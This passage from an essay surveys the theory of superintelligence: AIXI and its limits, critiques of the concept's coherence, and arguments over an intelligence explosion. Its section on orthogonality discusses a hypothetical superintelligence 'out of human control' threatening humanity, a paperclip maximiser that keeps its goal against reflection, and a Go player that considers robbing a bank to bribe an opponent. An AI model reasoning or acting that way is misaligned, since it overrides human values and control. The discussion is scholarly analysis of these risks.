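1. It treats every program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about the world, and gives a program of length *L* bits the starting weight 2<sup>−*L*</sup>.
2. It discards every program that disagrees with what it has observed so far.
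3. For each possible plan of action, it works out the total future reward according to each remaining program and takes the weighted average.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, and starts again from step 2.

Suppose that AIXI faces a red lever and a blue lever, and that only two programs are left, of 10 and 12 bits. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Both programs predict that the blue lever always gives a reward of 0.5. For the red lever, the shorter program predicts a reward of 0 and the longer one predicts 1.

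With one pull left, red has an expected reward of 0.2, so AIXI pulls blue. With ten pulls left, pulling blue every time yields 5, but AIXI can also try red once. If red gives a reward, which has a probability of 0.2, AIXI keeps pulling it and collects 10. If not, it goes back to blue and collects 4.5. The expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so AIXI tries red first. Nobody has to program it to be curious, because it explores whenever the information is worth more than the reward it expects to give up.

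A system that is best on average can still be worse than others at particular tasks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that you would not want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would drive better because it starts with knowledge of roads, though it would do worse than AIXI at almost anything else. Genewein and colleagues explain that the comparison is a little unfair, because AIXI is a method of learning and should get the same training data as its competitor. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a narrow set of tasks, and AIXI would overtake it only as the set became broader.

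The same book also mentions Hutter's proof that AIXI is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. This is a weak property, because even a program that always presses the left button has it. There is an environment that gives full reward for always pressing left and none for anything else, so any agent that behaves differently does worse there.

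### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI's calculations depend on identifying which programs agree with its observations. A computer could run each program and compare the output, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of these in advance. When a program has run for a year without output, a computer cannot always determine whether it is stuck or about to produce the right answer.

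Testers have the same trouble with the score, because it depends on *K*, the length of the *shortest* program for an environment. A tester who has found a 50-bit program can't in general be sure that a 40-bit program that is still running won't turn out to describe the same environment.

Computers can approximate AIXI, for example by running many programs for a limited time, then repeating with more programs and more time. The results improve very slowly because there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible strings of 100 bits to try as programs, and each further bit doubles the number. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior", which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. This makes the calculation possible in principle, but still impractical.

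In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the score into a practical test. A tester can't try every environment but can draw a random sample. The tester still has to choose a reference machine before sampling, so the score still depends on the choice of language.

It is an open question whether AIXI has much to do with the AI systems people build. Genewein and colleagues see a connection with large language models, which learn to predict text. Predicting well and compressing well are closely related, so training such a model on a huge range of text could be a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction. A designer would then add planning to get an agent. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some support to the idea that present methods could go a long way, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. They also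 say that modern AI did not mainly grow out of the theory.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only environments that a computer program can describe. No computer can run AIXI, so no program can describe it exactly, and none of its hypotheses is about a world that contains AIXI.

A robot controlled by AIXI could learn that hot surfaces lead to low rewards, and it might learn to avoid other minor damage in the same way. But it would have no hypothesis in which the computer in its chest does its thinking, so it could not predict that destroying the computer would end its thinking. It also could not learn this from experience, because it needs the computer to learn.

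Other agents of the same kind cause a similar problem. If two AIXIs play a game against each other, each has to treat its opponent as some computable process. Neither considers the correct hypothesis, and neither can add it, however long they play. An approximation that runs on a real computer still has part of this problem. If it tests many programs, it takes longer to run than any one of them, so it can't be one of the programs it tests within its own time limit.

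These gaps matter especially for a theory of superintelligence, because a real superintelligence would run on hardware that it could change or damage, and might well meet others like itself. In 2015 Fallenstein and colleagues worked on such gaps using "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about agents that can themselves consult the device.

In 2025 Meulemans and colleagues extended the AIXI framework. Genewein and colleagues report that the new version treats the agent as embedded in its environment and uses a wider class of environments, which can include other universal agents. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it has to learn about itself as well as its environment. Two such agents can each have a true hypothesis about the other. This fixes the fault in the theory but doesn't solve the problem of how much computation it requires,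 and nobody yet knows how to turn the mathematical ideal into an agent that engineers could build.

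## 2010 to 2026: whether the concept is coherent

Bostrom's definition and the Legg-Hutter score both rely on the assumption that one mind can be far more intelligent than another. Since 2010, critics have disputed this assumption for several reasons. If they are right, "superintelligence" may be like "the largest whole number", a phrase that sounds clear but can't refer to anything.

### Many abilities and no single scale

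In a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so calling a machine smarter than humans is meaningless. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which most people couldn't do, so animals can't be ranked on a single scale with humans at the top. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension on which all possible minds could be ranked.

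The philosopher David Pearce called intelligence a "folk concept" in an extract on the blog Qualia Computing. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the factor common to these tests *g*. Pearce dismissed *g* as a by-product of IQ tests that reflect one culture. Even if he is wrong about people, abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines. The program Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any human but can't do other mental tasks.

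However, a machine can exceed human intelligence even if different abilities share no common scale. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) takes "more intelligent" to mean higher on at least one dimension and lower on none. The profiles below are invented. Each row has its own unit, so values can only be compared within a row.

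| Domain | Best human | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 140 | 300 | 300 |
| Biology | 80 | 130 | 300 | 300 |
| Persuasion | 85 | 120 | 300 | 300 |
| Planning over months | 70 | 110 | 300 | 40 |
| Judging perfumes | 60 | 75 | 20 | 300 |

Machine A beats the best human in every row, so the comparison doesn't require adding its score in mathematics to its score in perfume. Häggström's rule can't rank A against B, but that doesn't affect the comparison between A and humans.

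Machines B and C each fail in one row, so under the strict rule neither is more intelligent than humans. This rule is too strict for ordinary use. It implies that people aren't more intelligent than mice, because mice have a better sense of smell, yet Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used mice as his example of far lower intelligence.

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows for exceptions, but it doesn't specify which ones. B and C both pass four rows out of five, yet C's failure is much worse. It couldn't run a drug trial, however much biology it knew, because a trial takes months of planning. The count also depends on how we divide up the domains. B fails ten rows out of 14 if we split perfumes into ten families of scent, but only one out of 54 if we instead split mathematics into fifty branches. "Virtually all" therefore has to mean something like "all the important ones",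 and people can disagree about which those are, though they can't reasonably disagree about Machine A.

Kelly also argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. This is often true, but a superintelligence only has to beat humans, not every specialised machine. Suppose a person has 100 units of mental resources and spends 20 on each of five domains. A machine with 1,000 units could spend 200 on each. It would lose to a specialist that spent all 1,000 on one domain, but it would beat the person in all five. A machine could have more resources than a person because a data centre isn't limited to the 20 or so watts that a human brain uses, or to the space inside a skull.

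Pearce proposed a richer concept, "full-spectrum superintelligence", with six requirements:

- binding perceptions into one unified experience
- having a self
- seeing things from other people's point of view
- telling what matters from what is trivial
- exploring different states of consciousness, such as dreams and psychedelic experiences
- doing the logical and mathematical work that IQ tests measure

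He thought faster computers would clearly improve only the abilities that IQ tests measure. But several other requirements involve consciousness, which most definitions deliberately leave out. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they felt anything. Pearce may be right that such machines would lack much of what people value in a mind. His demand for a way to tell what matters is harder to dismiss, because the choice between B and C depends on it.

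### Chalmers's argument without general intelligence

Chalmers's main argument for superintelligence is a more careful version of Good's. He admitted that it assumes a measure of intelligence, and he offered another version for readers who reject that assumption. This version uses two specific abilities, *G* and *H*, and has three premises:

1. People can create systems that have more *G* than people do.
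2. When a system has more *G*, the best system it can create has more *G* in at least the same proportion.
3. *H* is an ability that people care about, and enough *G* will bring *H* to any level.

Chalmers's example of *G* is programming ability, and *H* might be some kind of reasoning. Suppose that people score 100 at programming and can write a program that scores 110, which is 10 per cent more. By the second premise, that program can write one that scores at least 121, and so on. If each generation gains exactly 10 per cent, then after *n* generations the score is

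$$G_n = 100 \times 1.1^{\,n}$$

The score reaches a hundred times the human score after 49 generations. Under the third premise, reasoning improves too. The argument reaches this conclusion without defining intelligence.

The third premise is weaker than it seems because it doesn't specify how much *G* is needed to reach a given level of *H*. Suppose that *H* starts at 2 and rises by one point each time *G* grows tenfold. If *G* grows by 10 per cent a generation, *H* would take nearly 4,800 generations to reach 200. Each ability that people care about also needs its own link to *G*. Chalmers thought such a link more plausible for science than for happiness, though he added that a good designer might be able to create happy systems without being happy itself.

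Chalmers showed that superhuman abilities could grow without a single thing called intelligence, but his argument still needs a scale for programming ability. He conceded that if his original argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The same problem applies to programming ability, since "10 per cent better" means nothing until someone has chosen a unit.

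### No free lunch

In 1997 the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready proved "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well on average if every possible problem is given the same weight. Wolpert had proved similar results for learning. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet used this kind of result to argue that general intelligence does not exist, because if no method is better than any other overall, it seems that no mind could be either.

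A small example shows why the mathematics is right. Suppose that each day is either wet or dry, and a forecaster sees two days of weather and predicts the third. There are eight possible three-day records. Each pair of opening days begins two of them, one ending wet and one ending dry, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every forecaster, from a superintelligence to a child who always says "wet", is therefore right for four of the eight records.

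But in real weather the eight records are not equally likely. If four days in five are like the day before, a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 80 per cent of the time, and one who always predicts a change will be right 20 per cent.

The equal weighting is also strange for longer records, because nearly all of them are noise. Among all possible wet-or-dry records of 1,000 days, fewer than one in a thousand has enough of a pattern for a computer to shorten it by more than ten bits. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in 2017 that our universe is highly ordered, so theorems about complete disorder have little bearing on it. If the theorems ruled out superintelligence, they would also rule out people being more intelligent than mice.

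*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a single best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting". But a superintelligence only needs to do much better than people in the situations that actually come up, which doesn't require a rule that is best in every possible situation.

Good's definition has a problem if "all" intellectual activities includes every conceivable task. A machine asked "Will your answer to this question be no?" cannot correctly answer yes or no. If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer wasn't no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. A bystander who is asked what the machine will answer can get it right. The same kind of question can be put to a person, so no mind can be the best at everything. Such questions matter very little in practice, and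 Bostrom's definition excludes them by covering only "virtually all domains of interest".

### Bodies, cultures and brains

Chollet's better argument in the same essay was that intelligence depends on circumstances. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive long on the sea floor. Children who grow up without human contact don't learn to speak. The physicist Richard Feynman reportedly had an IQ of 126, a score that many unremarkable scientists share, so something other than a powerful brain must explain his success. Chollet concluded that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. On this view, a brilliant machine would achieve little on its own.

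Yudkowsky answered that some minds can handle far more kinds of situations than others. People, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived. Machines also don't have to start alone in a forest, because engineers train language models on much of what people have written, and a program can use a laboratory or a robot if someone connects it to one.

Chollet is right that nobody can measure a mind's ability without specifying what it has to work with. But we can still compare minds if we state the conditions, as Genewein and colleagues did when they limited their human experts to the technology of 2010. It makes sense to call a dolphin a better swimmer than any human, even though it would lose a race on land.

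In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that no computer could match human intelligence, let alone exceed it. They described the brain and nervous system as a complex system that changes constantly and depends on its surroundings. In their view, no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough to reproduce what it does, and computers can run only mathematical models.

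It isn't clear why a machine would have to reproduce the brain. Aeroplanes fly without closely copying birds. Chalmers pointed out that human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how to make it, and engineers similarly train neural networks to do things that nobody can write down as rules. He also replied to earlier objections from Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose by noting that a superintelligence wouldn't have to be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on a process that ordinary computers can't copy, people could try to build a machine that uses it.

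If Landgrebe and Smith are right, superintelligent computers are impossible to build, but the idea of one is still coherent, like the idea of a ship that travels faster than light.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued that humans have already reached the highest kind of intelligence. He compared the human mind to a universal computer, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thought that a mind able to create explanations can in principle understand anything that any other mind can, and he called humans "universal explainers". In his view, other minds could have more speed and memory, which people could make up for by using computers, but none could be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

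If this is right, it rules out Bostrom's quality superintelligence but not the speed or collective forms, since neither of those needs a new kind of thought.

Some evidence supports Deutsch. People have explained stars and atoms, although their ancestors had no use for such knowledge, which suggests that human understanding isn't limited to the problems for which it evolved. But this evidence comes only from things that people have managed to understand, and if some facts were beyond human understanding, nobody could list them as counterexamples.

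A bigger difficulty is that people don't have unlimited time. In 2016 three computer scientists worked out how far one can go in colouring the whole numbers red or blue before three numbers of the same colour must fit Pythagoras's equation, *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Using a supercomputer, they proved that this can be avoided up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The full proof took up about 200 terabytes. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about a quarter of a million years to read that much text.

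A defender of Deutsch could say that people do understand this result. They know how the program divided the problem into cases and why checking every case settles it, so the explanation is short even though the proof is long. That is a fair reply, but some important truths may have no short explanation. Suppose the simplest full account of some disease would take a person 10,000 years to learn. People could understand it in principle, but nobody would live long enough to. A machine that learned it in an afternoon could cure the disease, whether it had a better kind of mind or only a faster one.

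Some critics argue that a machine's solution doesn't count as intelligent if the machine can't explain it to any person, however patient. But people can often check that a solution works without understanding why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

### A word that changes its meaning

Another objection is that arguments about superintelligence change the meaning of the word halfway through, although each meaning may be coherent on its own. Critics have found three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's 2014 book. It sometimes means the ability to do most of what human minds do, sometimes a single measurable quantity, and sometimes skill at prediction and planning. They argue that an intelligence explosion needs a single quantity whose increases lead to further increases, while a machine that can hack, persuade and do science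 needs the full range of human abilities. If so, Bostrom can't use the same meaning for both claims.

But several abilities can drive each other's growth. Suppose a machine scores 100 in both programming and chip design, and each year each score rises by 10 per cent of the other. Both scores then double in a little over seven years, although neither could grow on its own and the calculation includes no single quantity called intelligence. The critics are right that someone would have to show that real abilities help each other in this way.

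Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made the most careful version of the charge. They were criticising this argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence.

The second premise is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any goal. The name compares intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, which are at right angles, so a point's position along one doesn't limit its position along the other. In the usual example, a superintelligence could want only to make as many paperclips as possible.

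Müller and Cannon thought both premises were true but about different kinds of intelligence. The first is about general intelligence, which includes everything human minds can do. The second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. People can think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and a mind that far exceeded humans in every domain should be able to ask the same. Müller and Cannon also pointed out that a program with purely instrumental skill at chess is no threat, because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

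Häggström replied that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but would rarely have a reason to change them. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser considers switching its goal to protecting ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result from each. Keeping its present goal will usually result in more, so it will keep that goal.

He described an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts the new goal, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then agree, because that would lead to more paperclips. Häggström added that this might not work on a machine designed to resist blackmail.

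Müller and Cannon asked why a superintelligent Go player could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but not that killing people is bad. Häggström answered that the player could consider both. But if "bad" means "likely to lose games of Go", the player would reject the thought about killing as false, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

This answer depends on what "bad" means. If there are moral facts that any sufficiently clear thinker would recognise and act on, the Go player has made a mistake, and a superintelligence should make fewer mistakes than people. Häggström accepted that the possibility of such facts leaves some questions open.

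He also said that if a machine gave up paperclips for something worthier, paperclips had never been its final goal. That makes it true by definition that a final goal survives reflection. It leaves open whether real machines will have such goals, and Häggström wasn't sure that humans do.

Defenders of the argument can still answer the charge that it changes the meaning of "superintelligence". A lawyer can build the best possible case for the prosecution without wanting the defendant to go to prison. Likewise, someone can be excellent at moral reasoning without caring about its conclusions. So "superintelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises, namely superhuman ability in every domain, including ethics. But with this broad meaning, the second premise is no longer true by definition, and its defenders have to show that superhuman moral reasoning wouldn't change what a mind wants.

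They also have to avoid claiming too much. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some of them of arguing that intelligence and bad goals can go together in theory, then relying on a stronger claim that makes hostile AI seem likely. Showing that something is possible doesn't establish how likely it is.

### A mind that rewrites itself

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that self-improvement could undermine the idea of a single superintelligence. Perrier thinks every change to a system relies on something that stays fixed, just as a file's name or history shows that an edited document is still the same one. Perrier calls this fixed thing a "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. But people expect a superintelligence to be able to rewrite everything, including its goals, its description of itself and the tests by which it recognises itself.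 If nothing stays fixed, it is unclear in what sense the later machine is the same one.

Perrier puts this into algebra. *U* is an operation that updates the system, and *D* is one that labels its parts. The paper then compares the two orders in which they can happen:

$$[U, D] = UD - DU$$

If the result is zero, the order of labelling and updating doesn't matter, so the update has preserved the distinctions between the parts. If it isn't zero, the update has disturbed those distinctions, and usually any self-description the system builds from them. In weak self-modification, at least one feature that can serve as the system's identity survives. In strong self-modification, the update disturbs every labelled part, and Perrier concludes that this generally leaves no unconditional basis for identity.

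The phrase "in general" matters because disturbing every part doesn't always destroy the whole. If a firm's two accountants swap desks and its two drivers do the same, every desk has a new occupant, but the accounts department has the same staff. Similarly, in Perrier's algebra, an update that swaps part 1 with part 2 and part 3 with part 4 disturbs all four parts but leaves parts 1 and 2 as a fixed pair, which could still serve as a basis for identity.

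Perrier also compares strong self-modification to the liar paradox, the sentence "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. But the mathematics shows only that an updated version of the system's old self-description can differ from a new description of the updated system, which may be confusing but isn't a contradiction. Similarly, someone who changes career could end up with a different CV by editing the old one than by writing a new one.

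The AI systems that Perrier discusses all keep something fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, changes its own behaviour and some of the standards for judging it, and Promptbreeder rewrites the instructions it uses to write later instructions. But Perrier says that neither system changes the whole basis on which it distinguishes its parts.

The usual definitions don't require self-modification. Good and Bostrom defined their machines by what they can do, so a machine that never changed could qualify. A series of machines could outperform people even if no two of them counted as the same machine. The objection about identity is more serious for claims about what a superintelligence will do over time, such as that it will keep its values or its promises. Those claims require some way to tell whether the later machine is the same one that held the values or made the promise.

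### Decisions with no best answer

Many definitions connect intelligence with making good decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* points out that decision theory often doesn't identify the best decision. Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop without knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. The numbers are invented profits.

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
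| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Maize | 7 | 3 |
| Millet | 4 | 4 |

No crop is worse than another in both kinds of year, so the farmer can't rule any of them out. There are three well-known ways to choose:

- A farmer who thinks that the chance of a wet year is 70 per cent, and wants the highest average profit, plants rice. Its average is 7, against 5.8 for maize and 4 for millet.
- A farmer who wants the worst result to be as good as possible plants millet, which never earns less than 4.
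- A farmer who wants to limit regret looks at how far each crop could fall short of the best choice for that year. The most that rice could fall short is 4, maize 3 and millet 6, so this farmer plants maize.

Decision theory doesn't treat any of these farmers as more intelligent than the others. The paper suggests that intelligence lies in drawing up a realistic list of what might happen, neither too short nor too long. But it acknowledges that this only replaces one vague word, "intelligent", with another, "realistic".

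An example from the paper shows how much depends on the list. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had responded. Without any assumption about the rest, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. A larger poll with the same response rate would hardly narrow the range. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond are like those who do. According to the paper, that assumption is not credible.

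A machine could still make such decisions better than people do, even if no one settles which rule is the most intelligent. If it could reliably forecast the weather, it would plant rice in wet years and millet in dry ones, and no farmer could earn more by following any rule. It could also look for a different kind of evidence about the poll, for example by following up people who hadn't answered. When there is no further evidence to find, a superintelligence may be unable to do better than a sensible person, just as it couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. According to the paper, present machine-learning methods are unlikely to surpass people at handling missing data, but some other approach might.

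The paper also does not count faster calculation as intelligence, since an abacus or a computer is just a device that people use. On a strict reading, a speed superintelligence might not count as superintelligent, even if it did a century of research in a month.

### Which definitions survive

None of these objections shows a contradiction in the idea of a machine far better than people at nearly all the intellectual tasks they care about. Kelly's comes closest to attacking the concept, but it fails because a machine could be ahead of people on every dimension. The trick question works only against definitions that include every conceivable task, and the no-free-lunch theorems only against those that weight every possible problem equally. Deutsch's argument would rule out minds of a higher kind but not faster ones. Perrier's applies to definitions that require unlimited self-modification,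 and Müller and Cannon's is about whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

The objections do show that the concept is vague, because people can disagree about which tasks matter, what equipment to allow and how large a lead is "far" enough. Many useful words are vague in this way. Nobody can say exactly how high a hill must be to count as a mountain, but Everest is certainly one. Machine A, with a much larger lead in every row, would be just as clear a case of superintelligence, though people could keep disagreeing about Machine B.

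## 2010 to 2026: whether superintelligence is likely

Many people who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon accept that machines could one day match a human mind. They disagree with those who expect superintelligence soon about what would happen next. Better machines might make each further improvement come faster, or the remaining problems might get harder too quickly for that to happen.

### Chalmers's argument

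Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called Chalmers's 2010 paper the first comprehensive analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument one step at a time, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument runs:

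1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also assumes that there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. The argument could therefore still be sound even if nobody ever built a superintelligence because every government permanently banned the research in 2050.

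Chalmers gave two reasons to expect AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. The argument from evolution has a gap. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion, everyone who wondered about it would live on a planet where it had, so our existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily.

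The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level minds, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate simulation is only more like the original brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, since engineers can nearly always improve a program or train it for longer. Engineers built today's leading systems with machine learning, so this step looks more plausible than it did in 2010. However, these systems are trained partly by imitating human writing, and imitation might stop improving them near the level of the people they imitate.

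For the last step, from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence. But it could fail before then, as it does in the earlier example where each gain is half the one before and ability never reaches 120.

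His evidence for the thesis was that Turing helped invent the computer while the average person of the time designed nothing important, so a small difference in ability can have large results. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) objected that one example from the start of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that progress will stay fast. The example is also about skill at design, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

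### A growth equation

The disagreement is easier to see in an equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{k}$$

*I* is the intelligence of the best machine, *t* is the time in years, *c* sets the pace, and *k* measures how strongly a machine's intelligence affects the speed of further progress. Suppose *I* starts at 1, the human level, and *c* is 1 per year.

| *k* | Formula for *I* | *I* after 10 years | Time until *I* reaches 1,000 |
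|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 36 | 61 years |
| 1 | *e*<sup>*t*</sup> | About 22,000 | 7 years |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − *t*/2)² | Already infinite after 2 years | 23 months |

When *k* is 1, intelligence grows by the same percentage every year, like money at compound interest. The percentage keeps rising when *k* is above 1 and keeps falling when it is below 1. Small differences near 1 have large effects, and nobody can measure *k* precisely enough to tell 0.9 from 1.1. With a *k* of 0.9, *I* reaches 1,024 after ten years, but with a *k* of 1.1 it becomes infinite in the same time.

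How long a given *k* lasts matters just as much. If *k* is 1.5 for one year and progress then stops, *I* reaches only 4. If *k* stays at 1.5 for 1.9 years, *I* reaches 400. A *k* of 0.5 that lasts for a century takes *I* to 2,601, so slow growth that continues can raise *I* more than an explosion that ends early.

The value of *k* combines two effects. More intelligent machines do more research, but the remaining research is harder. Bostrom's 2014 book, which Thorstad quotes, defined the rate of change in intelligence as "optimization power", the amount of good design work, divided by "recalcitrance", the design work each further gain requires. If design work grows as *I*² and recalcitrance grows as the square root of *I*, then *k* is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If recalcitrance grows as *I*<sup>1.5</sup> instead, *k* is 0.5. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand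 times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

As with Chalmers's argument, the result depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, so an estimate of *k* means little until someone says what one unit enables a machine to do.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denied that there is good evidence for the long period of very fast growth that an intelligence explosion requires. Even ordinary exponential growth may be too slow, since a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year.

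He also warned against assuming that a growth trend will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model that fit past data quite well predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and the projections Thorstad cites show it levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

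Much of Thorstad's evidence comes from research in other fields, where good ideas have become harder to find. He compared the process to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, but by the 2000s fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry added enough people and money to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

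The parts of a job that aren't automated limit how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose a research project takes 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of running experiments. A machine that did the thinking and programming instantly would still need 10 days for the experiments, so the project could go at most ten times faster. Thorstad applied the same arithmetic to the parts of an algorithm, and pointed out that better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can speed up a thousandfold overnight.

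He also thought physics would slow the growth. The transistors on the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them closer together produces heat that is hard to remove. These limits are real, but they don't show that human intelligence is close to the highest possible level. A company that can't make its chips any smaller can still buy more of them or write better software.

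His most interesting evidence is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad is right that supporters of an intelligence explosion have to choose a measure and defend it, but whether his own trends are linear also depends on the measure. In chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

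Thorstad also argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a fair objection to the claim he attacked, that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent than people in a short time. It is a weaker objection to the claim that machines will eventually do nearly all intellectual work better than people, which could be true even if growth slowed every year. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had drawn the same distinction in 2016. Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out in *The Singularity May Be Near* that Walsh gave six reasons to doubt runaway growth but never claimed that AI would fail to become superhuman. Yampolskiy had considered similar arguments a year before Walsh, along with evidence on the other side, and thought a singularity somewhat more likely than not.

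### When harder research still speeds up

Progress can accelerate even if each improvement takes more work than the last, provided that the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. In computer chips, for example, research productivity fell eighteenfold over 43 years, so each doubling in capacity needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before. The number of human researchers didn't double each time capacity did. If automated researchers had done the work, and their number had doubled with each doubling in capacity, the first doubling would have taken two years, the next about 14 months and the one after that about eight. All the doublings together would have taken less than five years.

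This shows that falling research productivity is not enough to rule out an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether each doubling in ability needs more or less than twice as much research as the last. This isn't a forecast for chips, because new designs need factories and the bottlenecks remain.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, used this kind of reasoning to reply to Thorstad and other sceptics. They separated a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argued that the weak version has better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also built a growth model to find out when the strong version would be true. An important number in such models is *r*, the number of times technology doubles when total research effort doubles once. If machines do the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down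 when it is below 1. The chip figures give an *r* of about 5.

For software, *r* is probably much closer to 1. When Kirk-Giannini posted a draft online, a reader checked the numbers against their source and found that one range of estimates should have been 0.82 to 2.42, not 0.082 to 2.42, and Kirk-Giannini agreed. The corrected range is much better for the singularity hypothesis, but it still includes values below 1, for which no explosion would occur.

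The same reader's deeper objection was to the model's assumption that doubling computing power doubles the number of AI researchers, and that doubling the researchers doubles the research they do. Copies of one program don't differ in the way people with different training do, so asking five copies of a chatbot for research ideas doesn't make the best idea five times as good.

Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company. If a machine could duplicate her, the company could either hire more engineers or make more Avas. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and specialise. New employees would bring variety, but later hires would be weaker on average as the company ran out of the best candidates. The reader agreed that a few Avas would be useful but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would have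 all her blind spots.

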